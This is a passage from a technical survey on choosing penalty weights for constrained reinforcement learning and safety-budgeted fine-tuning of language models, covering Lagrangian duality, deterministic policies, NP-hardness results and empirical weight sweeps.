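Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this fact to build a two-stage method that first computes λ* and then fine-tunes once with r − λ*c as the reward. They state each budget as a margin by which the new model's average safety score must exceed the original's. One variant of the method uses reward and safety models. Another needs only human preference data, from which it first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety. The second variant did slightly worse, mainly because those two models' probabilities approximated the scores poorly.

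In their main test, Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. They computed weights for eight safety margins with β = 0.1 and fine-tuned a separate model at each weight.

| Weight | Predicted change in safety score | 95% interval for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
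| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two, the fine-tuned model was safer than predicted. The weight needs only moderate precision. Between 0.50 and 0.75, the predicted score rises by about 6.5 per unit of weight, so an error of 0.01 in the weight changes the score by less than 0.1. Between 1.25 and 2.00, the score rises by only about 1.1 per unit, because the model's responses to a given prompt then vary less in safety.

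The calculation is more sensitive to the number of responses per prompt than to the number of prompts. For reasonably large margins, the computed weight stabilised with about 600 prompts. With fewer than 100 responses per prompt, it was too high, especially for strict margins, probably because a strict margin depends on very safe responses that the original model seldom gives, and a small sample contains too few of them.

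Fine-tuning each model took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours per run on a more powerful processor for an earlier method that keeps adjusting the weight. The figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the time saved. The benefit is greater for a designer who wants to try several budgets, because one batch of scored responses is enough to compute the weight for each budget.

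The budget applies to the safety model's scores, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that if the true optimum also satisfies the constraint under the estimated scores, the resulting policy misses the true margin by at most an amount proportional to the safety model's error.

### Choosing among responses without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compute λ* in the same way but leave the language model unchanged. In their best-performing version, Best-of-N, the model writes several responses to each prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest r − λ*c. They tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. With weights below λ*, the responses exceeded the budget. With weights above it, they met the budget but were less helpful than they could have been. λ* was 0.6 for Llama.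 The pattern was the same for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

λ* only approximately solves the constrained problem for Best-of-N, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as the solution. Best-of-N always keeps the response with the highest score, however small its lead, whereas π_λ gives two responses with nearly equal scores nearly the same boost. The two procedures can therefore have different expected costs at the same weight, so the experiments are better evidence for the match between them than the theorem is.

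They also bound the error in the estimated weight, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. With reward and cost scores between −1 and 1, weights up to 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is e⁸⁰, so no feasible number of responses would make the guarantee useful.

When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses in place of the reward and cost models, the ratings hardly changed with the weight. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is plausible, but the result also shows that a weight can keep one measure of harm within budget while barely changing another.

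### When a network has to represent the policy

The exact solution assumes that the designer can choose any distribution over responses, but a fine-tuned network can produce only some of them. The argument for a unique maximiser relies on the average of two tied policies scoring higher than either. The network may be unable to produce that average, so the argument no longer holds.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, shows that the duality gap depends mainly on the parametrisation gap, which measures how closely the network can approximate any given policy. If the network can represent every policy exactly, the duality gap is zero. Huang and colleagues similarly say that fine-tuning at λ* with their method approximates the budgeted optimum if the network can represent every policy and there is enough training data.

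The weight that is best when the policy can be any distribution may not be best for a network, so a designer should measure the trained model's cost. If the cost misses the budget, the computed weight is still a reasonable place to start searching for a better one.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a different objection, that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over the models produced during training, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of large models. It proposes a fixed weight on a penalty that applies only to cost above the limit. The objection is fair against methods that keep changing the weight. It does not apply to the KL-regularised optimum at λ*, which is a single policy, although a network may not represent that policy exactly.

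### Outcomes that must never happen

Without regularisation, a finite problem always has some finite weight that works, even for the smallest feasible budget. Regularisation removes that guarantee. The delivery robot's smallest feasible budget is 1, which it can meet only by never taking the fast route. With the entropy bonus, however, p is a logistic function, which is never exactly zero. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that entropy regularisation forces the optimal policy to give every action a non-zero probability.

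The same holds for language models. The factor exp((r − λc)/β) is positive at every finite weight, so π_λ can produce any response that π_ref can. If the budget equals the lowest cost that π_ref allows, no finite weight meets it exactly, unless all responses to the same prompt have the same cost. Chittepu and colleagues search for the weight within a bounded interval partly because the minimising weight may otherwise not be finite.

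A modest weight can nevertheless make the probability of a forbidden response very small. Suppose that forbidden responses to a prompt have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0. A weight of λ then multiplies the odds of a forbidden response by exp(−λ/β). If β is 0.1 and the model gives a forbidden response 10% of the time at a weight of zero, a weight of 1.16 reduces that probability to one in a million and a weight of 1.85 reduces it to one in a billion. Each further thousandfold reduction requires increasing the weight by only 0.69.

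If even that is too much, the designer can change the reference policy instead of the weight. For example, a filter can reject forbidden responses and make the model draw again, which sets their probability under π_ref to zero. Since π_λ is a multiple of π_ref, it also gives them zero probability for any weight. This works only as well as the filter recognises forbidden responses.

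## Deterministic and memoryless policies, and budgets that no weight reaches

In a finite problem, every feasible budget has a supporting weight only because the agent may randomise, and many designers do not want it to. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees. The operator would struggle to account for, reproduce or explain such a decision. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make it reproducible, but the operator can still only tell a customer who got the worse offer that it was chosen at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to self-driving cars that change lanes at random. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write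 that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability.

A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so without randomising the achievable set shrinks from a polygon to a finite set of points. These include the polygon's corners, and weights can still reach the corners on the frontier. A designer who can randomise doesn't need the points inside the polygon, because some mixture of corners earns more reward at the same cost. If randomising is forbidden, one of those interior points may be the best policy within budget.

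Banning randomization can greatly reduce the reward. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts in a left or a right state. Suppose it starts on the left 51% of the time. The best policy within the limit stays there with probability 0.04 and earns 0.98. The only deterministic policy within the limit always stays there and earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy can get.

### A third route

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a middle route, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. If the budget is 2 and the robot may not toss a coin, this is its best choice, because the slow route earns only 4 and the fast route costs too much. For a weight to return the middle route, the route must score at least as well as each of the others:

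5 − 2λ ≥ 10 − 4λ, which requires λ ≥ 2.5;

5 − 2λ ≥ 4 − λ, which requires λ ≤ 1.

No weight meets both conditions.

| Weight | Score of slow route | Score of middle route | Score of fast route | Route returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | fast |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | fast |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | slow or fast |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | slow |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | slow |

On the chart, the middle route is the point (2, 5), one unit below the line joining the other two. As the weight rises, the robot switches directly from the fast route to the slow one.

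Without the middle route, any weight above 2 returned the best deterministic policy, even though the duality gap was 2. Adding the middle route halves the gap to 1, but then no weight returns the best deterministic policy. The two cases differ in how much of the budget the best policy leaves unused.

Let π* be the best allowed policy. With the constant λd included, its penalised score is F(d) + λ(d − J_C(π*)). If π* is a maximiser at λ, this score equals g(λ), which is at least F(d) plus the duality gap. Hence

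λ(d − J_C(π*)) ≥ duality gap.

The slow route leaves one unit of the budget unused, so a weight of 2 or more can make up for a gap of 2. The middle route uses the whole budget, so no weight can make up for a gap of any size.

A designer who searches over weights for the three-route robot ends up with the slow route, which earns 1 unit of reward less than the middle route. The loss may be smaller in problems with many states. Denardo and colleagues showed that the randomised optimum for one budget can be a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. The lower-cost policy is within budget and is a maximiser at λ*. If the agent seldom visits the state where the two differ, this policy earns nearly as much as the randomised optimum. Its loss compared with the best deterministic policy within budget is then also small, because that policy cannot earn more than the randomised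 optimum.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several rewards and no agreed way to weigh them against each other, met the same difficulty in a small test world called Deep Sea Treasure. The agent steers a submarine through a grid with ten treasures on the sea bed. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. Each treasure is worth more than any nearer one, so the shortest path to each of the ten is an efficient policy.

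The eight treasures in between all lie below the line that joins the nearest and the farthest. Without discounting, this line has a slope of 123/18, or about 6.8. The submarine should head for the farthest treasure if the penalty per step is below 6.8 units of treasure, and for the nearest if it is above. Papers in this field call such a front "concave" because it curves inwards, although a frontier that is a concave function curves outwards.

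In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained submarines using weighted sums of time and treasure, with weights evenly spaced from time only to treasure only. They used Q-learning, in which the agent learns to estimate the value of each action in each state. With weighted sums, they found two of the ten efficient policies, those for the nearest and the farthest treasure.

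A nonlinear alternative, the Chebyshev function, found eight. It sets a target for each objective slightly above the best value seen so far. For each action, it multiplies the distance from each target by that objective's weight, and the agent picks the action whose largest weighted distance is smallest. The submarine still almost never went for the treasure worth 24, because one more step leads to a treasure worth 50. Van Moffaert and colleagues suspect that their weights, spaced 0.1 apart, were too coarse to separate the two. Shah and Jeewa (2025), who also use Deep Sea Treasure as a benchmark, caution in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* that the Chebyshev method is not guaranteed to converge to an efficient policy.

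*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) traces the limitation of weighted sums to 2008 work by Vamplew and others, and describes it as an inability to find deterministic policies in the inward-curving parts of a front. The restriction to deterministic policies is essential. If the submarine has a budget of 14 steps, its best single destination is the treasure worth 50, which is exactly 14 steps away. But a submarine that heads for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18, and for the nearest otherwise, also takes 14 steps on average and brings back about 90. This mixture is a maximiser at the weight of 6.8. It doesn't help if the limit represents the air supply, because every trip to the farthest treasure takes 19 steps.

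### One response from a list

A system that has a language model write several responses and then returns one of them also chooses among isolated points. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, study this choice when users disagree about what a good response is. They give each response a value that is lower than its average rating if ratings vary,

V = −(1/β) ln E[ exp(−βR) ],

where R is the rating of a randomly drawn user and β > 0 determines how heavily low ratings count. The average rating minus V is the response's risk premium. Under a budget, the system returns the response with the highest V among those whose risk premium is at most τ. Under a penalty, it returns the response with the highest V minus λ times the risk premium.

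The main text of *DARC* describes these as two equivalent ways to tune the trade-off, but a lemma in its appendix proves only that a weight can return any efficient response whose point is supported. The lemma does not cover an efficient response below the line joining two others. If three responses had the robot's costs as their risk premiums and its rewards as their values, a limit of 2 would select the middle response, but no weight would. The lemma measures quality by the average rating instead of V, but this only changes the required weight by one. The limit also applies to each prompt separately, so responses to different prompts cannot share a budget as the fleet of robots did.

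A weight is unnecessary for a short list of responses, because the system can discard every response above the limit and return the best of the rest. Zou and colleagues do this, but when every response is above the limit, their system chooses from the whole list and so exceeds the limit.

Sequential decision problems usually have too many deterministic policies to check one by one. A problem with a hundred states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ such policies.

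### How hard the best deterministic policy is to find

Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Feinberg's proof starts from one of these, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way streets has a round tour that visits every junction exactly once. Szepesvári works through a version of the argument:

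1. Each junction is a state, and each street leaving it is an action. A deterministic policy picks one street at every junction.
2. The agent starts at a junction s₀ and earns 1 each time it leaves s₀. If it returns every m steps, its discounted total is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). If it never returns, its total is 1.
3. With N junctions, two constraints require the total to be at least 1/(1 − γᴺ) and at most 1/(1 − γᴺ).
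4. A deterministic policy meets both only if it returns to s₀ every N steps. It cannot pass any other junction twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever without returning. Its path is therefore a Hamiltonian cycle.

Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies both constraints is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the tour exists. Optimisation is hard even with one constraint, because if the agent must minimise its total while keeping it at or above 1/(1 − γᴺ), the minimum equals that limit exactly when the tour exists.

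Randomising removes the difficulty. With four junctions and γ = 1/2, the required total is 16/15. If the agent can return every three steps, which earns 8/7, or never return, which earns 1, it can choose between the two at random at the start. Choosing the three-step loop with probability 7/15 gives an expected total of exactly 16/15, whether or not the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The three-route example shows that weights cannot always find the best deterministic policy. Feinberg's result implies that no fast method can always find it exactly, unless every problem in that large class has a fast solution. McMahan gives a fast approximation algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps and one budget, in which deterministic policies may also use the history. For each level of reward, the algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least that much, and then picks the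 highest level whose cost is within budget. In the three-route example, a reward of 5 costs 2 and anything higher costs 4, so with a budget of 2 the algorithm picks the middle route.

Over several steps, the agent's state includes the reward it still has to earn. When the agent picks an action, it also sets a target for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these targets meets the current target. The algorithm can then work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP. The number of possible targets may be enormous, so the algorithm rounds them down. This makes the targets easier to meet, so rounding never pushes the cost above the budget. The final policy's reward is within ε of the best deterministic policy's.

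The running time grows in proportion to H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of a fixed maximum size. This is much faster than checking every policy, but doubling the number of steps still multiplies the bound by 128.

With two or more budgets, even finding one deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore gives an algorithm that lets each cost exceed its budget by up to ε. The resulting policy has at least as much reward as the best deterministic policy that respects the budgets.

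### When the state supplies the randomness

In some continuous problems, banning randomisation does not change the frontier. An MDP is atomless if every individual state has probability zero, both as the starting state and as the next state after any action. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, assume such an MDP with discounting, bounded rewards and a fixed distribution of starting states. They prove that for every policy, some deterministic policy has exactly the same expected totals, for any finite number of rewards and costs.

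The agent can use the state in place of a coin. Suppose the delivery robot, again with its original two routes, measures the wind before it leaves, and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it takes the fast route whenever the reading is below 1/3, it does so a third of the time, so its expected cost is 2 and its expected reward is 6, the same as with a coin. Yet it always makes the same choice at the same reading. With a coarser sensor that shows only ten equally likely values, the robot can take the fast route at most 30% of the time without exceeding the budget, which gives an expected cost of 1.9 and an expected reward of 5.8.

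For a single decision, the result follows from Lyapunov's theorem on the values an atomless measure can take. A sequence of decisions is harder because changing the action in some states also changes which states come up later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy move from one deterministic policy to another by switching the action on a gradually growing set of states. No single state has positive probability, so the expected totals change continuously. With one total, the policies along the way therefore attain every value between those of the two original policies. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the argument to several totals by induction.

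The achievable set is then the same convex set as with randomising, and the frontier is concave. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, use this to prove a zero duality gap for deterministic policies, again under Slater's condition. They consider the atomless assumption mild because physical systems usually have continuous noise. The assumption can be more demanding for the starting state. A robot that always sets off from the same charging point, with nothing to measure, starts in one state with probability 1. A deterministic policy must then always make the same first decision, which is the only decision in the delivery robot's case.

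Deterministic policies can still tie at the correct multiplier, as Rozada and colleagues warn. If the wind has no effect on either route, every rule based on the wind scores the same at a weight of 2. But a reading that affects the trade-off can break the tie. Suppose that x, again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, measures how clear the fast route is, and that this route earns 8 + 4x, which still averages 10. At a weight of λ, the robot should take the fast route if

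8 + 4x − 4λ > 4 − λ, or x > (3λ − 4)/4.

A weight of 20/9, about 2.22, puts this threshold at 2/3. The robot then takes the fast route a third of the time, with an expected cost of 2 and an expected reward of 6.44. The only tie is at a reading of exactly 2/3, which has probability zero, so for practical purposes the weight reproduces the budgeted optimum.

The operator can also explain this rule, because the robot takes the fast route only when that route is clear enough to be worth the risk. The rule based on an irrelevant wind reading is also deterministic, but it is hardly a better explanation than a coin toss for a pedestrian who asks why the robot came that way.

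To learn a deterministic policy, Rozada and colleagues add small penalties for large actions and large weights, and adjust the policy and the weight together. Montenegro and colleagues object that this method relies on the environment's randomness to explore, and that its guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁸ for an error of ε, so halving the error multiplies the number of samples by 262,144. They instead train with random noise added to the actions or to the policy's parameters, then switch the noise off. Under their assumptions, this also converges to the best deterministic policy.

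### Robots that forget and robots that cannot coordinate

A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current observation alone. If an agent using such a policy cannot tell its states apart, its frontier can bend inward even when it may randomise. The rule that converts a coin mixture into a stationary policy sets separate action probabilities for each state, and an agent that observes only part of the state may be unable to follow it.

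Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions that look identical to its camera. Turning left at both leads to the fast route, and turning right at both leads to the slow route. One turn each way leads to a dead end, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. A memoryless robot must turn left with the same probability p at both junctions, so

J_R = 10p² + 4(1 − p)² and J_C = 1 + 3p².

The best memoryless policy under a budget of 2 has p = 0.577. It earns only 4.05, because the robot ends up at the dead end almost half the time. No weight returns this policy. Its penalised score is

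(14 − 3λ)p² − 8p + 4 − λ.

If λ is below 14/3, the score curves upwards in p, and its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. For any higher λ, the score falls as p increases from 0, so the maximum is at p = 0. Every weight therefore makes the robot always turn left or always turn right. A robot that remembers its first turn can instead turn left at the first junction with probability 1/3 and repeat whichever turn it made at the second, which earns 6 at a cost of 2.

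Separate agents face the same problem when they have no shared source of randomness. Suppose two robots carry one long crate and each picks a route on its own. If they pick different routes, they abandon the delivery, again for a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. If they choose the fast route with probabilities p and q, then

J_R = 10pq + 4(1 − p)(1 − q) and J_C = 1 + 3pq.

The best choice under a budget of 2 is again p = q = 0.577, for a reward of 4.05. For a fixed q, the penalised score is a straight line in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 scores at least as well as any other p. The same holds for the second robot. At every weight, some pair of deterministic choices therefore maximises the penalised score, and the budgeted optimum never does. If the robots agree on one random number before they set off, they can take the fast route together a third of the time and earn 6.

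McMahan lists coordination between agents as an advantage of deterministic policies. Here, two robots that never randomise can both take the slow route and earn 4, only 0.05 less than the best they can do by randomising independently.

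## Neural network policies and what sweeps over the weight show

A neural network also restricts the policies that an agent can use. Its parameters, written θ, determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The full class of randomised policies has a concave frontier because it contains a policy for every point on the line between any two others. A network may be unable to represent the policies in between, so its frontier can dip below that line. Training usually changes θ in small steps and may stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a large one would. A policy at such an optimum does not maximise the penalised objective, so the theorems about weights do not apply to it.

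### Policies with a single peak

Paternain and colleagues point out that when actions are continuous, most networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. The agent then typically draws its action from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with that mean, which has only one peak and so cannot concentrate its probability around two widely separated actions.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a heading. The fast route starts 30 degrees to its right and the slow route 30 degrees to its left, and its heading must be within 5 degrees of a road to find it. Any other heading leads to a dead end, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. If the robot draws its heading from a narrow bell curve, it can find one road almost every time, but if the curve is wide enough to reach both roads, it usually misses both.

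Under a budget of 3, an unrestricted robot takes the fast route two thirds of the time and the slow route otherwise, which earns 8. The best bell-curve policy also takes the fast route two thirds of the time, but it ends at the dead end the rest of the time, so it earns about 6.7 overall. No weight returns this policy, because aiming straight at the fast route scores higher at weights below 3.3, and aiming straight at the slow route scores higher at weights above 1.3.

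### A bound for networks that can imitate any policy

Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss is small if the network can closely imitate every policy. They call a network ε-universal if, for every policy π, some θ gives a policy π_θ whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in total in every state. Their theorem, which also assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, is

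P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − ( B_r0 + ‖λ*_ε‖₁ B_r ) · ε/(1 − γ).

Besides the discount factor γ, the symbols have the following meanings:

- P* is the best reward within budget over all randomised policies. With one cost, it is F(d).
- D_θ* is the lowest upper bound that the penalty problems give when the agent can use only the network's policies.
- B_r0 is a limit on the size of the reward in a single step, and B_r is the same for the costs.
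- λ*_ε is the list of multipliers for a stricter problem, in which every budget is lower by B_r ε/(1 − γ), and ‖λ*_ε‖₁ is their sum.

The stricter problem provides a safety margin, so a network that imitates a policy meeting the stricter budgets stays within the original ones despite its errors. The term with B_r0 covers the reward lost through imperfect imitation, and the term with the multipliers covers the reward lost to the margin. If no policy can meet the stricter budgets, the multipliers are infinite and the bound gives no information.

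The formula needs a correction for ordinary discounted totals. A lemma in the same paper shows that the occupancy measures of π and π_θ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Converting an occupancy measure into a discounted total means dividing by 1 − γ again, so the last factor should be ε/(1 − γ)². The formula is correct as printed if we multiply every total by 1 − γ.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a mistake, after which it earns nothing, and its network cannot reduce the chance of a mistake below 1% per step. With γ = 0.99 and a budget too loose to matter, the best policy earns 100 and the best policy the network can represent earns about 50. Here ε is 0.02, so the printed formula bounds the loss at 2, when the actual loss is about 50. The corrected formula bounds it at 200, which is correct but uninformative, since the best policy earns only 100.

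The bound is also useless for bell-curve policies when the policy they approximate divides its probability evenly between two narrow, distant ranges of actions. Every bell curve then differs from that policy by about 1 or more, so ε cannot be small.

Even when ε is zero, the theorem bounds a value, not the cost of the policy that a solver returns, so if policies tie at the multiplier, the solver can still return one that is over budget. The safety-margin argument shows that some network within budget achieves nearly P*, but it does not show that any penalty weight would lead a solver to return that network.

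### The two-bridge experiment

To illustrate the theorem, Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid from left to right over one of two bridges. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest path used a bridge the researchers had labelled unsafe, and the safe bridge required a detour. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability.

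The training method alternated between improving the policy at the current weight and adjusting the weight. One version used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to compute the best path exactly at each weight, and the duality gap effectively vanished. The other version took a single gradient step each time, changing the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises its score fastest. The gap then shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it comes close to zero. Both agents learned to use the safe bridge.

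An agent that always uses the safe bridge leaves its 1% allowance unused, so it earns slightly less than the randomised optimum. Dijkstra's algorithm always returns a single path, so it cannot return that optimum at any weight. The vanishing gap therefore confirms that the values agree, as the zero-gap theorem predicts, but it does not show that some weight returns the optimum.

The researchers also made the policy coarser by grouping grid squares and giving every square in a group the same action probabilities. The gap grew as the groups got larger, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful route. Such an agent is like the memoryless robot that has to make the same choice at two different junctions.

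### How training can miss the maximum

The quarter-circle example of Ramirez and colleagues, with loss cos x and cost sin x for x between 0 and π/2, also shows how gradient training can go wrong. At a cost limit of 0.6, the best single x is about 0.644, where the frontier's slope is 0.75.

With a penalty weight c, the penalised loss is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −(cos x + c sin x), is negative throughout the range, so the loss is concave and its minimum is always at an endpoint. At c = 0.75, the penalised loss is 1 at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 1.25 at the constrained optimum, x = 0.644. Its minimum is 0.75, at x = π/2.

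Gradient descent, which moves x downhill in small steps, may not find that minimum. It converges to x = 0 from any starting point below 0.644 and to x = π/2 from any starting point above it. Two runs with the same weight but different starting points can therefore end with costs of 0 and 1.

In general, the dividing point is arctan c. If every run starts at x = 0.5, the cost jumps from 1 to 0 at a weight of tan 0.5, or about 0.55, whereas the true minimisers switch at a weight of 1. The weight at which the cost jumps can therefore depend on where training starts.

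A failed run can also produce a false bound. If a designer at c = 0.75 mistakes x = 0 for the minimum, they will calculate a lower bound of 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55 on the loss of any solution within the limit. But randomizing between the two ends can meet the limit on average with an expected loss of 0.4. The true minimum gives a valid bound of 0.3.

Tossing a coin to choose between two solutions helps only if the limit applies to an average. Ramirez and colleagues mostly consider requirements on a single finished model, such as having at least half of its parameters equal to zero. A coin toss between a dense network and a very sparse one never produces a network with half of its parameters equal to zero.

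### Arguments in favour of a fixed penalty

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several arguments for penalties. A fixed penalty suits soft preferences, needs no change to ordinary training software, and often gives an acceptable result after moderate tuning. Constrained training can be hard because designers have to estimate the constraints from small batches of data, and training may oscillate or diverge. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data.

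They reply that penalised training is just as noisy and no more likely to generalise. They also found that letting the weight adjust automatically made a run 5.2% longer on a small classification task and 1.6% longer on a sparsity task. Either increase is small for a designer who would otherwise need several runs to find a weight.

The argument about difficulty still partly holds. On the quarter circle, the simplest method of adjusting the weight during training does not converge either, so the researchers need a damped version, equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. They also grant that an acceptable trade-off may be enough where compliance is negotiable. A fixed weight is then reasonable even if it does not reproduce any particular budget.

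### What a successful sweep looks like

Designers often look for a suitable weight with a sweep, in which they train a separate policy at each of several weights and record its reward and cost. The theory gives some checks on the results. If every run finds a true maximiser, neither cost nor reward can rise with the weight. Moreover, if the weights λ₁ < λ₂ give policies with different costs, the two inequalities behind that result also imply

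λ₁ ≤ ( J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ) / ( J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₂) ) ≤ λ₂.

The extra reward per unit of extra cost must lie between the two weights. If consecutive runs have weights of 1 and 2, and the higher-cost policy gains 5 units of reward for each extra unit of cost, at least one run has failed to find an optimal policy for its weight.

If each policy exactly maximises the penalised objective, the recorded points trace a concave curve, because none of them can land in a dip of the frontier. An inward bend in the sweep is therefore evidence of imperfect training or noisy measurement. A dip in the frontier can appear in the sweep only as a jump between points.

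### Sweeps over eight simulated tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran the most detailed of these sweeps, on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks with separate rewards and costs. In four tasks, a small robot moves around a plane, for example to reach a goal or press buttons, while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a walking or running robot has to move forward as fast as it can within a speed limit. They tested 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with ten training runs of 35 million steps at each weight, and recorded the average reward and cost over the last 5% of training.

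In six tasks, both averages fell steadily as the weight rose. In the pushing task and the task with Hopper, a one-legged robot, reward rose slightly over small ranges of weights. Reward can't rise with the weight if the policies are exact maximisers, and the researchers suspect the rises come from smoothing the curves over highly variable runs.

The weight at which the average cost crossed a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 for pushing to 4.33 for pressing buttons. Lowering the limit to 10 raised these two weights to 2.24 and 7.95, so a weight that suits one task or limit may be much too low or too high for another.

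The plots of reward against cost had three different shapes:

- In the circling task, reward rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and slowly after that. This is the concave shape for which a suitable weight exists at each budget.
- In the button task, the slope was roughly constant, which is close to the straight frontier on which policies tie.
- For Hopper, reward rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, then slowly up to about 300, then steeply again. The last change bends the curve inward, so the points cannot all come from exact maximisers of a fixed penalty problem.

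These plots are weaker evidence about fixed weights than they seem, because the researchers rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient at every update before multiplying it by λ. The effective penalty weight is therefore λ times a factor that changes during training. With exact gradients, the reward and cost terms could cancel only at λ = 1, since the cost term is λ times as long as the reward term. Reward would keep rising at any smaller λ, and cost would keep falling at any larger one. Noise presumably turns this abrupt switch into the smoother curves the researchers observed.

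Averaging over runs may also hide jumps in cost. The average over ten runs is the expected result of picking one of the ten policies at random, with equal probability, and following it. If five runs end with a cost of 0 and five with a cost of 50, the plot shows a cost of 25, which none of the policies has.

To test the chosen weights, Spoor and colleagues took the weight at which each average cost curve crossed the limit and trained ten new policies at that weight. In the circling task with a limit of 25, the new policies had an average cost of 4.75. In the four speed tasks with the same limit, the averages were between 0.5 and 6.3. With a limit of 400, they were between 284 and 506, with standard deviations from about 200 to 430. A weight chosen from the average cost curve may therefore give an individual policy whose cost is far above or below the limit.

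The curve also depends on the training algorithm. All these results come from PPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each update. In a smaller trial on the circling task, the SAC algorithm gave a different curve, with a worse trade-off between reward and cost. At least part of that curve must be due to how SAC trains, since PPO found better policies for the same task.

### Older and coarser sweeps

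Earlier sweeps tested fewer weights. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested weights of 1, 5 and 50. In its Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. The robot behaved recklessly at a weight of 1 and earned little or no reward at 5. The sweep doesn't show whether a weight of 2 or 3 would have worked.

Failed training could plausibly explain the result at a weight of 5. When the weight was adjusted automatically in the same task, the robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th iteration. A robot penalized heavily from the start may never learn to run, even if running inside the safe area would score higher than standing still.

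Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six simulated robots. To prolong the life of the motors, the average torque had to stay below 25% of a fixed scale. Several results would be impossible if the trained policies were exact maximisers. For a swimming robot, raising the weight from 0 to 0.00001 increased torque from 30.4% to 37.4% and cut the reward from 94.4 to 65.1. For a two-legged walker, raising it from 0.1 to 100 increased torque from 13.6% to 17.8% and cut the reward from 823.5 to 266.1. A humanoid used more torque at the highest weight, 30.5%, than at any other.

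Training penalised the discounted sum of torque, while the table reports the average. That difference could explain small reversals, but it does not easily explain why a policy got worse on both measures. No weight brought the humanoid below 25%, though given these failures, this is weak evidence that no suitable weight exists.

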